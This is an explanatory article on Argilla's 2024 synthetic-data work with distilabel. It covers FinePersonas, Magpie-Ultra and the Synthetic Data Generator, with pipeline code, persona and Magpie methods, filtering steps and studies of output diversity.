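# Argilla's 2024 distilabel projects: FinePersonas, Magpie-Ultra and the Synthetic Data Generator

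## What Argilla built in 2024, and how a distilabel pipeline works

Argilla makes open-source software for building the datasets that train language models. In 2024, the year it became part of Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models and datasets, its team released two datasets and a web app. FinePersonas contains about 21 million short descriptions of kinds of people. Magpie-Ultra contains conversations in which a single large model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, wrote both the questions and the answers. The Synthetic Data Generator is an app that generates a dataset from a plain description of it. All three involve synthetic data, which is training data written by a model instead of a person, and were built with distilabel, Argilla's Python library for generating and judging text with language models.

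### The company and the order of the releases

Argilla started as Recognai, with a product named Rubrix, and the name changed in October 2022, according to Argilla's blog. Its main tool lets people label and correct data together. distilabel was available by December 2023, when Argilla described it as generating data that the older tool helps people curate.

Argilla's co-founder and chief executive, Vila Suero, announced on 13 June 2024 that the company was joining Hugging Face. In *Argilla is joining Hugging Face*, Vila Suero (2024) wrote that the two teams had already worked together for a year and a half. Hugging Face paid $10 million, and Metz (2024), in *Hugging Face CEO says he hears from 10 AI founders a week*, reported that all 13 employees would stay on as an independent team under the Argilla name. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according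 to Nusca (2026), in *It's official*.

Argilla generated Magpie-Ultra with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. By 14 August, Lambert (2024) had listed version 0.1 of the dataset in *Artifacts Log 3*, a newsletter on open models. Magpie-Align, the group that invented the method behind the dataset, counted 50,000 conversations in that version. A later version had a million. FinePersonas also dates from 2024, probably from the second half, since it follows a recipe that Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024) made public on 30 June. Hugging Face announced the last of the three projects, the Synthetic Data Generator app, on 16 December in *Introducing the Synthetic Data Generator* (2024).

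These dates matter to anyone who wants to train on the data now. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks the model second of the 67 the research group was tracking when the model was released, and 169th of 248 today.

### Why open developers wanted synthetic instructions

Companies that release a model with open weights let anyone download the numbers that make up the trained network, but they rarely release the examples that taught it to behave as an assistant. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama-3-Instruct as an example. Its weights are public but its fine-tuning data is private, so outsiders can run the model but cannot repeat or study the training that made it useful.

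The missing examples are mostly for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In SFT, developers show the model instructions paired with the responses it should give, and adjust its weights to make those responses more likely. The method is simple, but it requires a great many good pairs.

Open developers had few datasets for this stage of training. Lambert called the lack of them "by far and away the biggest factor" holding open recipes back, and noted that the most popular one, UltraFeedback, had only about 50,000 samples. Xu and colleagues wrote that the official Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on more than 10 million data points. The two figures do not count quite the same thing, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference.

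Hugging Face ran into the shortage itself. *SmolLM2* (2025), the paper on its family of small models, reports that the 1.7-billion-parameter base model did better than others of its size. But after the team fine-tuned it on public datasets, it did worse than the chat versions of those models. The team then built a new instruction dataset, SmolTalk, which includes Magpie-Ultra and takes some of its personas from FinePersonas.

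Paying people to write the pairs is slow and expensive. Having a model write them is cheap, but Xu and colleagues report that datasets made with earlier methods, most of which expanded a small set of seed questions, became less varied as they grew. A model given the same prompt a million times tends to return to the same few subjects. Much of the design of FinePersonas and Magpie-Ultra makes sense as a response to this problem, since changing the persona or system prompt gives the model a different starting point.

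### Steering, scoring and removing repeats

A system prompt is text that comes before a conversation and tells the model what role to play or what subject to cover. Xu and colleagues used one to make a general chat model produce mathematics questions, and another to make it produce questions in Chinese. Dataset builders can therefore use system prompts to control a model's output without training it.

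A reward model scores responses. Its developers usually train it on examples in which people or other models have picked the better of two answers, so its scores reflect their preferences. A raw score is hard to interpret on its own, so Xu and colleagues computed r* − r_base, where r* is the score of the response in their dataset and r_base is the score that the same reward model gave to an untuned base model's answer to the same instruction. A positive difference suggests that the instruction and response are useful for training, while a negative one suggests that training on them could make the model worse.

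An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text, and a separate model computes it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This turns likeness of meaning into a distance. For each instruction *i* with embedding e(i), Xu and colleagues found the distance to its nearest neighbour:

d(i) = min ‖e(i) − e(j)‖, over all j ≠ i

An instruction with a d close to zero has a near-copy somewhere else in the data.

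Deduplication removes such copies. A model learns little from seeing the same question reworded a thousand times, and the builder has paid to generate every version. Comparing embeddings catches paraphrases. MinHash, which takes less compute, estimates how many short runs of words two texts share, so it finds copied wording but misses rewrites. distilabel's README lists optional add-ons for both.

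### A pipeline from loader to published dataset

distilabel has a small vocabulary. Argilla's *Quickstart* defines a *step* as any building block of a pipeline, a *task* as a step that prompts a language model, and an *LLM* as the model itself, which can run on the user's own machine or on a commercial service. The user joins the steps into a directed acyclic graph: rows move forward along the connections and never loop back. Each row is a dictionary whose keys are column names, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains, and steps pass the rows along in batches. Most of what happens in a pipeline comes down to adding, renaming or dropping columns.

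**Loading.** The first step supplies rows, either from a dataset on Hugging Face or from a list in the user's own script. Argilla's distilabel tutorial *Create a social network with FinePersonas* pairs each of three social-media posts with each of three personas. This gives nine starting rows, each with a `post` column and a `persona` column.

**Generating.** Next comes a task. The most general is TextGeneration, which takes a prompt template with gaps in it and a list of the columns that fill the gaps. For every row it completes the template, sends the result to the model, and adds two columns: `generation`, with the model's reply, and `model_name`, as Argilla's *TextGeneration* page sets out. Suppose the template is "You are {{ persona }}. {{ question }}". In this invented example the loader supplied the first two columns and the task added the other two:

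| `persona` | `question` | `generation` (new) | `model_name` (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a night-shift nurse | What makes a good breakfast? | Something light, because I go to bed straight afterwards. | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| a marathon runner | What makes a good breakfast? | Porridge and a banana, two hours before I set off. | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |

The question is the same in both rows, and only the persona makes the answers differ. The whole pipeline fits in a short script:

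```python
from distilabel.models import InferenceEndpointsLLM
from distilabel.pipeline import Pipeline

# Two steps: one loads the rows, the other prompts the model
from distilabel.steps import LoadDataFromDicts
from distilabel.steps.tasks import TextGeneration

question = "What makes a good breakfast?"
rows = [
    {"persona": "a night-shift nurse", "question": question},
    {"persona": "a marathon runner", "question": question},
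]

with Pipeline(name="breakfast") as pipeline:
    load = LoadDataFromDicts(data=rows)
    answer = TextGeneration(
        llm=InferenceEndpointsLLM(
            model_id="meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct"
        ),
        template="You are {{ persona }}. {{ question }}",
        columns=["persona", "question"],
    )
    load >> answer

if __name__ == "__main__":
    result = pipeline.run()
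    result.push_to_hub("my-name/breakfast", include_script=True)
```

The `>>` sign connects one step to the next. Steps pass data only through named columns, so a mismatch in column names stops the run. Argilla's *Execute Steps and Tasks in a Pipeline* shows the typical case, in which a loader supplies a column named `prompt` while TextGeneration expects `instruction`. The run fails with an error that names the missing column, and a one-line mapping from the old name to the new fixes it. The same guide recommends a dry run first, which by default uses batches of a single row. This is worth the extra minute on a large job with a paid model. distilabel also caches finished outputs, so it can resume a long run if the user interrupts it.

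Renaming columns is also useful when a pipeline branches. The social-network tutorial sends its nine rows to three copies of one task, whose system prompts ask for a reply of at most 200 characters from a supporter, a troll or an alarmist. All three copies would otherwise write to `generation`, so the tutorial gives each branch its own column name. Llama 3.1 70B generates all 27 replies.

**Scoring and filtering.** Later steps can use a second model as a judge. The PrometheusEval task, for instance, assesses a response and adds its feedback and verdict as columns. Other checks run code instead. One task in Argilla's gallery executes a function call that a model has written and records in a true-or-false column whether the row is worth keeping. Someone still has to decide how strictly to filter on these columns, and a strict filter can help. Argilla reported that it improved a model by discarding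 half of an existing preference dataset based on AI feedback. The judge's mistakes can end up in the data, so it is a good idea to have people review a sample. Mistral AI's *Create a Mathematical Preference Dataset with distilabel* includes human review by sending the judged answers to Argilla's labelling tool.

**Reformatting and publishing.** In the tutorial, the last step on each branch rearranges the post and the reply into the layout that fine-tuning programs require. distilabel then returns a *Distiset*, a bundle with one subset for each branch's last step, so the tutorial produces three small datasets. Training a model on them requires other software. One command uploads the bundle to Hugging Face with an automatically generated description page. Since version 1.3.0, the same command can also upload the script, but Argilla's *Using the Distiset dataset object* shows that the user has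 to request this.

The script is worth asking for because it contains the prompts, model names and settings that an outsider needs to judge where a synthetic dataset came from. Running it again may not produce the same rows, because the model's output is partly random.

Distilabel's original developers no longer work on it and plan no further features or fixes, according to their notice in a copy of the README on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Distilabel's approach of building datasets column by column is still used in Nvidia's *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), with which the company has generated personas that match census statistics.

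### Choosing between the three

The projects suit people at different stages of the work. FinePersonas is a set of personas drawn from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web text that Penedo and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*, and it is useful only to someone who has a prompt to put the personas into. Magpie-Ultra is ready for training as it is. The *Synthetic Data Generator* lets people use distilabel's components through a form. According to its README, a programmer who needs more than the form offers can run the same components locally with a different model.

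| Project | Input | What the model does | Output | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePersonas | Educational web pages | Describes a kind of person who fits each page | About 21 million personas of a sentence or two | Someone with a generation prompt who wants more varied results |
| Magpie-Ultra | System prompts and the opening markers of a user's turn | Llama 3.1 405B writes both sides of a conversation | 50,000 conversations in version 0.1; a million, before filtering, in the later version | Someone fine-tuning a chat model who wants finished data |
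| Synthetic Data Generator | A description in ordinary language | A hosted model drafts a system prompt, then writes the rows | A new dataset on Hugging Face | Someone who does not program, or who wants a quick first version |

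## FinePersonas: drawing personas from web pages and writing with them

FinePersonas uses the method behind PersonaHub, Tencent AI Lab's persona collection. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) argued that personas can vary a model's prompts on a larger scale than seed examples or lists of topics can. Someone can list the topics in a narrow field such as mathematics, but hardly everything people ask about. Personas are easier to collect because a model can infer one from almost any text, and they fit into almost any prompt.

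### From a text to a persona

Ge and colleagues showed a model a piece of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. The model returned a paediatric nurse for a clinical guideline on injections for children, and a gaming enthusiast for a page about mobile games. More detailed texts led to more specific personas, and the researchers also prompted the model for as much detail as possible.

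This misses people who leave few traces on the web, such as children and beggars. So Ge and colleagues added a second step, in which the model generated people with a close relationship to an existing persona. From the nurse, it generated a child with a chronic illness and a drug company sales representative. The team repeated this step six times for each starting persona.

Billions of descriptions made this way contain many repeats. Ge and colleagues used MinHash to remove personas with nearly the same wording, then compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is at most 1 and is lower when the texts have less in common. They dropped personas that scored above 0.9 against another, leaving 1,015,863,523 personas. They suggested a stricter limit, such as 0.5, for anyone who needs fewer personas and more variety.

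At first outsiders could download only 200,000 of these. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), a study of personas in data labelling, kept 198,039 of them after cleaning, a few of which still described groups or institutions. Tencent released another 370 million, all experts, in February 2025. FinePersonas has 21,071,228 entries, according to a comparison of large persona collections in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk, 2026). In 2024 it was therefore about a hundred times larger than the public part of PersonaHub.

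### What educational web pages do to the mix

Argilla applied the recipe to FineWeb-Edu. The sample code in Argilla's *TextClustering* page loads a dataset whose name contains both "personahub" and "fineweb-edu". FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, which Penedo and colleagues built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. To find the educational part, Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B rate pages and trained a smaller classifier on the ratings, according to *SmolLM2*. The strict version of FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, and a looser one described in Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report has 5.4 trillion.

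FinePersonas probably contains many teachers, students and specialists, because its personas come from web pages filtered for educational value. A page explaining photosynthesis, which suggests a biology teacher, is more likely to pass that filter than a complaint about a landlord, which suggests a tenant. The published samples fit this expectation. Argilla's social-network tutorial picks personas at random and prints two: an environmental science teacher (or ecology student) and a physics or chemistry teacher. *MapExplorer* (2024), a paper on generating text from two-dimensional maps of a dataset, prints a geography teacher, a meteorologist and a public health specialist. These five entries are too few to estimate proportions.

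The skew also appears outside FineWeb-Edu. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk merged four other persona sets, including PersonaHub, and labelled 23% of the resulting personas as educational technology. They attribute this to a bias towards education and careers in all four sources.

Their work also suggests that the 21 million rows in FinePersonas may not describe 21 million distinct kinds of people. They started with about 40 million descriptions from four sets. Deduplicating with MinHash left 4.2 million, and comparing embeddings then left about one million. Some of the loss may come from overlap between the sets, and FinePersonas was not one of them, so its own rate of duplication could be quite different.

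Many entries contain "or" or "likely" because the model was guessing at the person behind a page. MapExplorer's meteorologist, for example, is "a meteorologist or a radar technician". This is fine if the persona only has to suggest a subject, but a developer who wants a chat character with a stable identity would first need to rewrite the entry to describe one person.

### Finding the right personas

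The 21 million descriptions are too many to read through, so Argilla also published a sample of 100,000, grouped by theme. The sample includes an embedding for each persona, made with gte-large-en-v1.5, and a list of each persona's nearest neighbours, according to *MapExplorer*. Someone who needs personas of nurses can embed the word "nurse" with the same model and take the personas whose embeddings are closest.

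The grouping starts from those embeddings. An algorithm called UMAP reduces each one to two coordinates, trying to keep similar personas close together, so that the collection becomes a map with a point for every persona. DBSCAN then looks for crowded areas on the map. It has two main settings, a distance and a minimum number of points, which Argilla's sample code sets to 0.3 and 30. For a persona at point x, the neighbourhood is

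N(x) = { y : ‖x − y‖ ≤ 0.3 }

and x is a core point if N(x) contains at least 30 points, counting x itself. DBSCAN joins core points that lie within 0.3 of each other into one cluster and adds the points around their edges. Everything else gets the label −1, for unclustered.

Argilla's *DBSCAN* page notes that the distance setting limits each link in this chain, not the width of the whole cluster. A cluster can therefore stretch from physics teachers through engineering lecturers to working engineers if there are enough personas in between.

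In the last step, Llama 3.1 70B takes ten personas from each cluster and generates three labels that should fit them all. distilabel copies these labels to every persona in the cluster. This takes little compute because the model runs once per cluster instead of once per persona, but the labels may describe personas at the edge of a cluster badly. The labels are good for finding a likely group, but it is worth reading a few dozen of its entries before using it.

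### Writing with personas

Argilla's social-network tutorial generates 27 replies by combining nine pairs of a post and a persona with three follower types (supporter, troll and alarmist). The system prompt describes the follower's attitude, and the troll's version includes instructions to be sarcastic and provocative. The user message contains the persona, the post and a question about what this person would say.

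One of the posts is a question about whether to have chicken or beef tacos late at night. Argilla prints a reply from the physics or chemistry teacher persona, written in the sneering tone of the troll follower type. The teacher calls the choice "just a collision of molecules in your stomach" and recommends the option with more calories for its kinetic energy.

The tutorial's final step pairs each post with its reply but leaves the persona in a separate column. The pairs therefore include three different troll replies to the taco post, with nothing to explain why they differ. A model trained on these pairs may learn to write like a troll in general, but it can't learn to write like a particular person unless the developer also puts the persona into the training prompt.

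The best-documented large-scale use of FinePersonas is at Hugging Face, where the SmolLM2 team needed data to teach a small model to summarise and rewrite text. The team took personas from PersonaHub and FinePersonas and prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to write emails, tweets, LinkedIn posts and notes from their points of view. The same model then summarised and rewrote these texts, producing about a million summaries and 600,000 rewrites for the datasets Smol-Summarization and Smol-Rewrite. Both datasets belong to SmolTalk, a larger collection with only about a million samples in total, so the team must have left out many of the summaries and rewrites.

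Here the personas added variety to the source texts, and so to the summaries and rewrites, without the model having to play a role when it summarised or rewrote them. This seems sensible, since readers don't want a summary in a persona's voice.

*SmolLM2* reports that adding the two datasets, along with a third, Smol-Constraint, improved the model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. But the team had designed Smol-Constraint to resemble IFEval, so the gain is weak evidence that personas help.

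### Do personas make the output more varied?

In the better-known of their two tests of the personas, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1.09 million mathematics problems, each for a different persona, and GPT-4o solve them. After training on 1.07 million of these, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-7B correctly answered 64.9% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, against 49.6% for Alibaba's own chat version of the model. That is a large gain, although the two scores may come from slightly different marking methods. It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from the personas, because that would require a comparison with a second Qwen2-7B trained on the same number of problems that GPT-4 had written without them.

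In the other, more relevant test, Ge and colleagues took pairs of similar personas, had a model write a problem for each, and measured how similar the problems were. Even when the personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. The problems became more alike when the prompt also required every problem to be about finance and probability, because a more specific prompt leaves less for the persona to change.

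In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compare text generated with detailed personas, with coarse personas and with none. They used personas from PersonaHub, not FinePersonas, so their results carry over only as far as the two collections are alike. They took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly, a human-written dataset, and 100 detailed personas. They made a coarse version of each persona by keeping only its first clause, so that a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 answered every prompt with every persona, and once without a persona. The paper reports 100,000 responses for each kind of persona, although 100 prompts times 100 personas makes 10,000.

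They repeated each condition with an instruction to keep the answer about as short as the human-written one. One of their measures is the compression ratio, the size of the text divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a lower ratio means more variety. The human answers had a ratio of 2.51.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama, with length limit | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, with length limit |
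|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Coarse persona | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.20 |

Personas helped a little, but the extra detail made no difference with Llama and almost none with DeepSeek. For Llama, asking for a shorter answer lowered the ratio by 0.20, over three times as much as adding a detailed persona. For DeepSeek, the persona lowered it by 0.09, slightly more than the 0.07 from the length limit, but the limit was far more effective at reducing the reuse of long phrases across answers. Llama reused such phrases more often with personas than without. The abstract of the published version, *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025), describes the gains from detail as "minimal" compared with those from a length limit.

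These results are a good reason not to pay for elaborate personas, but they probably understate the effect of personas in a large pipeline. Every score in the table covers answers to 100 different prompts, so even the condition without personas started with 100 different subjects. Someone building a synthetic dataset often has a single prompt, such as "write an email", and a million rows to fill, so the persona may be the only thing that changes from row to row.

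Kambhatla and colleagues also looked at instructions that a model had written for personas, which is closer to that situation. These instructions were less varied than human-written ones on all five of their measures. PersonaHub's set had a compression ratio of 2.84, against 2.58 and 2.47 for two human-written sets. So personas don't bring a model up to human variety, but the comparison can't show whether they helped, because it doesn't include instructions that a model wrote without personas.

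Two studies from 2026 offer limited evidence on whether personas make generated text more varied. *PersonaHate* (2026) used personas to generate examples of hate speech for research. A sample of 5,000 of its texts contained 25,129 different words, compared with 13,593 in 5,000 texts from an older synthetic set. But the older set came from other models, and the paper's ratios of distinct words to total words imply that the PersonaHate sample was about 60% longer, which would itself increase the vocabulary. In *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026), simulated users with generated personas used 11,105 different words over 100 interviews about sweets, and baseline users used 11,138. The paper still concludes that personas can vary what the users talk about, which a word count might well miss.

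On balance, a short persona is an easy way to change a text's subject, but it has much less effect on style. A length limit is also worth trying. Generating 100 rows with personas and 100 without costs almost nothing, so a builder can check the effect with the actual prompt before a long run.

### Whom the personas represent

How often a kind of person appears in FinePersonas depends on how many educational web pages led a model to describe that kind of person. The dataset is not meant to be representative, which would require each kind of person to make up the same share of it as of some real population.

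Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models and found that only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population, and about half mentioned no attributes such as age or gender in the main text. These omissions are serious in experiments that draw conclusions about users, which are the review's main concern. They matter less when personas are used to generate a million different emails.

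Nvidia bases its Nemotron-Personas on population data instead of web pages. According to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), the American set has a million entries, built from US Census Bureau statistics and a statistical model of how traits occur together. The records are also much fuller than the one or two sentences in FinePersonas. *ProactBench* (2026) says each has a short summary of the person's character and descriptions of their work, sports, arts, travel and food. *PersonaLedger* (2026) prints part of an entry about Jonathan, a retired manufacturing manager in Wickliffe who plays golf every week, supports the Cleveland Browns and leads tours for the county historical society, details that would be hard to infer from a web page about weather radar.

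Nemotron-Personas have since become a common choice for training data as well. *NeMo Data Designer* reports that the research institute Ai2 used the American set to generate about 220,000 checked instruction records for each fine-tuning mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models. According to Nvidia's *Designing Nemotron Personas*, the company made data for Nemotron 3 Super by having one model play a user and another play an agent with a set of tools, and it gave the user model a persona from the same set. These uses don't show that matching the census made the data better, because an instruction that a program can check is equally useful whether the imaginary person asking is 30 or 70. Richer records and a well-maintained dataset could explain the choice just as well.

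Personas need to be representative when readers will take the results as describing a population, most clearly in simulated surveys. *PERSONA* (2024), which tests whether models can serve people with conflicting values, also needs them. It drew its profiles from the census records of real Americans and used GPT-4 to help remove the 8.5% that were inconsistent. Web-derived personas would skew the results of such work because teachers would be overrepresented. Census figures solve only part of the problem, because they supply attributes such as age, occupation and region, and a model usually invents the rest. *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch*, a position paper by Li and colleagues (2025), reports that biases in model-written personas can make simulated populations deviate significantly from real outcomes.

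For some tasks, having personas from a particular group matters more than having every group in the correct proportion. The company APTO used Nvidia's Japanese personas to test how a model responds to elderly users. After safety training, the success rate of 100 attack prompts fell from 6% to 0%. Such a test requires personas with a stated age, but a typical FinePersonas entry gives little beyond an occupation.

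For summaries, rewrites, mathematics problems and general instructions, variety is enough, because each row is good or bad on its own. A well-summarised email is useful whoever supposedly wrote it. Gaps in the personas can still cause problems, since a model trained only on emails from teachers and scientists may do badly on a misspelled one from a tenant. A builder can reduce the skew by taking the same number of personas from every cluster instead of sampling the whole collection at random. It also makes sense to include some rows labelled −1, because unusual people are the least likely to have 30 close neighbours.

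## Magpie-Ultra: having Llama 3.1 405B write both sides of a conversation

In the Magpie method, a chat model writes both the user's message and the answer. No one has to write a prompt for it, whereas using a persona to change what a model writes about still requires one. Argilla used the method to make Magpie-Ultra, which became the largest part of SmolTalk.

### Getting a user's message out of a chat model

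A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with special marker tokens between the speakers. Xu and colleagues write the input for a single question as

x = T_pre ⊕ q ⊕ T_post

where q is the user's message and ⊕ joins pieces of text. In Llama 3, the pre-query template T_pre is a marker that opens a header, the word "user", and a marker that closes the header. The post-query template T_post is a marker that ends the user's turn, followed by the same kind of header with the word "assistant". Normally a chat program sends all three parts, and the model writes the answer.

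Magpie sends only T_pre. The model continues the text, and since a user's message followed this header throughout its fine-tuning data, it writes one. In one example, Llama 3 produced a question about which materials to use for building a nest. Further calls turn the message into a conversation:

| Call | Text sent to the model | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user header | A user's message |
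| 2 | The user header, that message, an end-of-turn marker and the assistant header | A response |
| 3 | Everything so far, an end-of-turn marker and the user header | A follow-up message |
| 4 | Everything so far, an end-of-turn marker and the assistant header | A second response |

It isn't obvious why this works so well. Developers often mask user messages during fine-tuning, which means they don't train the model to predict them. Xu and colleagues report that Magpie produces good messages even from models trained this way. They suggest that the models keep an implicit memory of what users' messages look like, but leave the question open.

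The first call is identical every time, so all the variety comes from randomness in the choice of words. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.2 with Llama 3 8B, the average distance from a message to its nearest neighbour rose from 0.33 to 0.50, while average quality fell from 3.19 to 2.88 on a five-point scale. For the responses, where accuracy matters more than variety, they had the model always choose the most probable next token.

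Messages also take far less compute to generate than responses. For MagPie-Pro, a dataset of a million conversations from Llama 3 70B, four A100 graphics processors needed 3.5 hours to generate the messages and 150 hours to generate the responses. It therefore makes sense to generate more messages than necessary and discard the weak ones before generating any responses.

Xu and colleagues compared Magpie with Self-Instruct, an older method that expands a set of seed questions. They had Llama 3 8B generate 100,000 conversations with each method, then fine-tuned the same base model on each dataset. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of a reference model, the Magpie version won 15.7% of the time and the Self-Instruct version 4.0%. This is good evidence for Magpie, because the generating model and the number of conversations were the same.

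The model that writes the responses also matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced Llama 3 8B with Qwen2-7B for this step, the fine-tuned model's win rate on another test, AlpacaEval 2, fell from 22.7% to 15.0%, with both figures corrected for answer length. A loss of a third seems large and is a reason to use a model as strong as Llama 3.1 405B, though Xu and colleagues conclude that Magpie depends little on the response model.

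### Using system prompts to choose the subjects

Without a system prompt, a model tends to produce the most common kinds of question. More than half of MagPie-Pro is requests for information, and only a small share is reasoning. A model fine-tuned on 300,000 of its conversations scored 47.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 71.7% for Meta's own chat version. Xu and colleagues then used system prompts to generate 150,000 conversations about mathematics, code and reasoning. Adding these to the training data raised the score to 63.1%.

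distilabel has two tasks for this. The Magpie task takes a system prompt from each row of an existing dataset, while MagpieGenerator creates its own rows and chooses among the prompts in its settings. This example adapts one from Argilla's *MagpieGenerator* page:

```python
from distilabel.models import InferenceEndpointsLLM
from distilabel.steps.tasks import MagpieGenerator

model = "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct"

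generator = MagpieGenerator(
    llm=InferenceEndpointsLLM(
        model_id=model,
        tokenizer_id=model,
        magpie_pre_query_template="llama3",
        generation_kwargs={"temperature": 0.8, "max_new_tokens": 1024},
    ),
    n_turns=3,
    num_rows=1000,
    system_prompt={
        "math": ("You help users solve mathematics problems.", 0.8),
        "writing": ("You help users improve their writing.", 0.2),
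    },
)
```

The numbers 0.8 and 0.2 are the probabilities of choosing each prompt. distilabel records the choice in a column named `system_prompt_key`, so dataset builders can later count or rebalance the subjects. By default, it leaves the system prompt out of the finished conversation.

The words "math" and "writing" are labels that the model never receives. In Argilla's original example, the prompt labelled "math" reads "You're an expert AI assistant", which would not make mathematics questions more likely and could even lower the quality of the messages. When Xu and colleagues added a general system prompt about a helpful assistant, the messages became easier and lower in quality. They recommend using no system prompt by default, so one is probably worth adding only if it names a subject or a language.

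The generator also draws a prompt once per batch, not once per row. With k batches and a probability p, the share of rows with a given prompt has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / k)

If a batch holds 50 rows, a run of 1,000 rows has only 20 draws, and the share of rows that use the mathematics prompt has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The run could easily end up with 70% or 90% mathematics instead of 80%. In a run of a million rows, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points. For a small dataset, the Magpie task is better because the user can set the exact number of rows for each prompt.

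### Faults in the sample output

Argilla's sample conversations, generated with Llama 3 8B, contain several mistakes. In one, the user asks what a social media campaign will cost, then starts to answer with a numbered list whose first item is time. The assistant's turn continues the list from item 2. The user's message also contains the non-word "ammol", and "I're" appears in several samples.

The system prompt can leak into the user's message too. In one example on Argilla's page for the Magpie task, the system prompt describes an assistant that helps students with calculus, and the first "user" message begins "That's me!", as if in reply to that description. In another sample, the user asks how to work with limits and then explains the notation, as a tutor would.

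Many of the messages stop in the middle of a sentence because of a token limit, not because of the method itself. Some of Argilla's examples allow only 64 new tokens per message, and a higher limit would fix the problem.

Xu and colleagues also saw models slip out of the user's role in later turns, especially the 8B model. To reduce this, they added a system prompt saying that the user will ask a series of related questions. Argilla's three-turn example includes the same prompt and still has the list that changes speakers. Llama 3.1 405B probably makes fewer such mistakes, but a sample of the user turns in any Magpie dataset is worth checking.

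Masking user turns during fine-tuning limits the damage from bad user messages, because the model does not learn to produce them. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the announcement of a later small model, says that the team did this. But masking leaves the assistant's turns in the training data, including any that start a list at item 2.

### The two releases

The first release, version 0.1, has 50,000 conversations. Magpie-Align describes them as raw, but Lambert mentions filtering, so it is safer to check the quality than to assume the bad rows are gone. The loading code in Oumi (2025), an open-source training library, reads one instruction and one response from each row. A model trained on this version therefore gets no practice with follow-up questions.

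For the later release, the team generated a million conversations with three exchanges each. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* says the dataset covers coding, mathematics, data analysis, creative writing, advice and brainstorming. According to *SmolLM2*, the team used system prompts to balance the subjects. They generated the conversations with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct-FP8, which stores most of its weights in 8 bits instead of 16. This roughly halves the memory the weights need, from about 810 gigabytes to 405, a useful saving when generating six million messages. Hugging Face released the SmolLM2 models on 2 November 2024, according to Turing Post, so the later release of the dataset probably existed by then.

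### Filtering the million conversations

*SmolLM2* lists four models used to filter the later release. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model from the same family as the generator, checked the quality of the instructions. In Xu and colleagues' version of this step, a model rates each message from "very poor" to "excellent" for clarity, specificity and coherence. Because a model may rate text from its own family too highly, they repeated the ratings for one of their Llama datasets with Qwen2-7B. Its ratings were higher than Llama's, which suggests that this bias had not inflated the scores.

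The pipeline then ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's classifier for unsafe content. This step probably removed few rows, because an earlier version of Llama Guard flagged only 0.65% of MagPie-Pro. About two thirds of those rows were flagged for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice.

The team then scored the conversations with ArmoRM, a reward model. The choice of reward model can affect how well the trained model performs. Xu and colleagues used two reward models, each to pick better and worse answers for a further round of training. The model trained on ArmoRM's choices won 45.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 37.9% with the weaker reward model.

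Finally, the team used embeddings from gte-large-en-v1.5, which Argilla also used for FinePersonas, to remove conversations that were very close in meaning to others. *SmolLM2* doesn't give the cut-offs for any of the four filters, so anyone repeating the process would have to choose their own.

Filtering can raise a model's score on one benchmark while lowering it on another. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a model trained on 300,000 filtered conversations from MagPie-Pro scored 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2, against 24.2% for one trained on the full unfiltered million. But on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the first model followed every instruction in 29.8% of prompts, compared with 33.8% for a model trained on an unfiltered set of the same size. Their filter kept the longest responses, which may have taught the model to ignore limits on length.

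Strict filtering removed most of the data generated for Smol-Constraint, another part of SmolTalk. The team used the Magpie method with a targeted system prompt to generate 550,000 instructions with detailed constraints, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the responses. Removing pairs with contradictory constraints or incorrect responses left 56,300. The team then removed every pair that shared a run of ten words with the IFEval test, because training on a test's questions makes its scores unreliable. This left 36,000 pairs, about one for every 15 instructions generated.

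### How well Magpie-Ultra trains a small model

SmolTalk contains 431,000 Magpie-Ultra conversations, about 39% of its 1.1 million samples. The next largest part, a mathematics dataset named NuminaMath-CoT, has 112,000.

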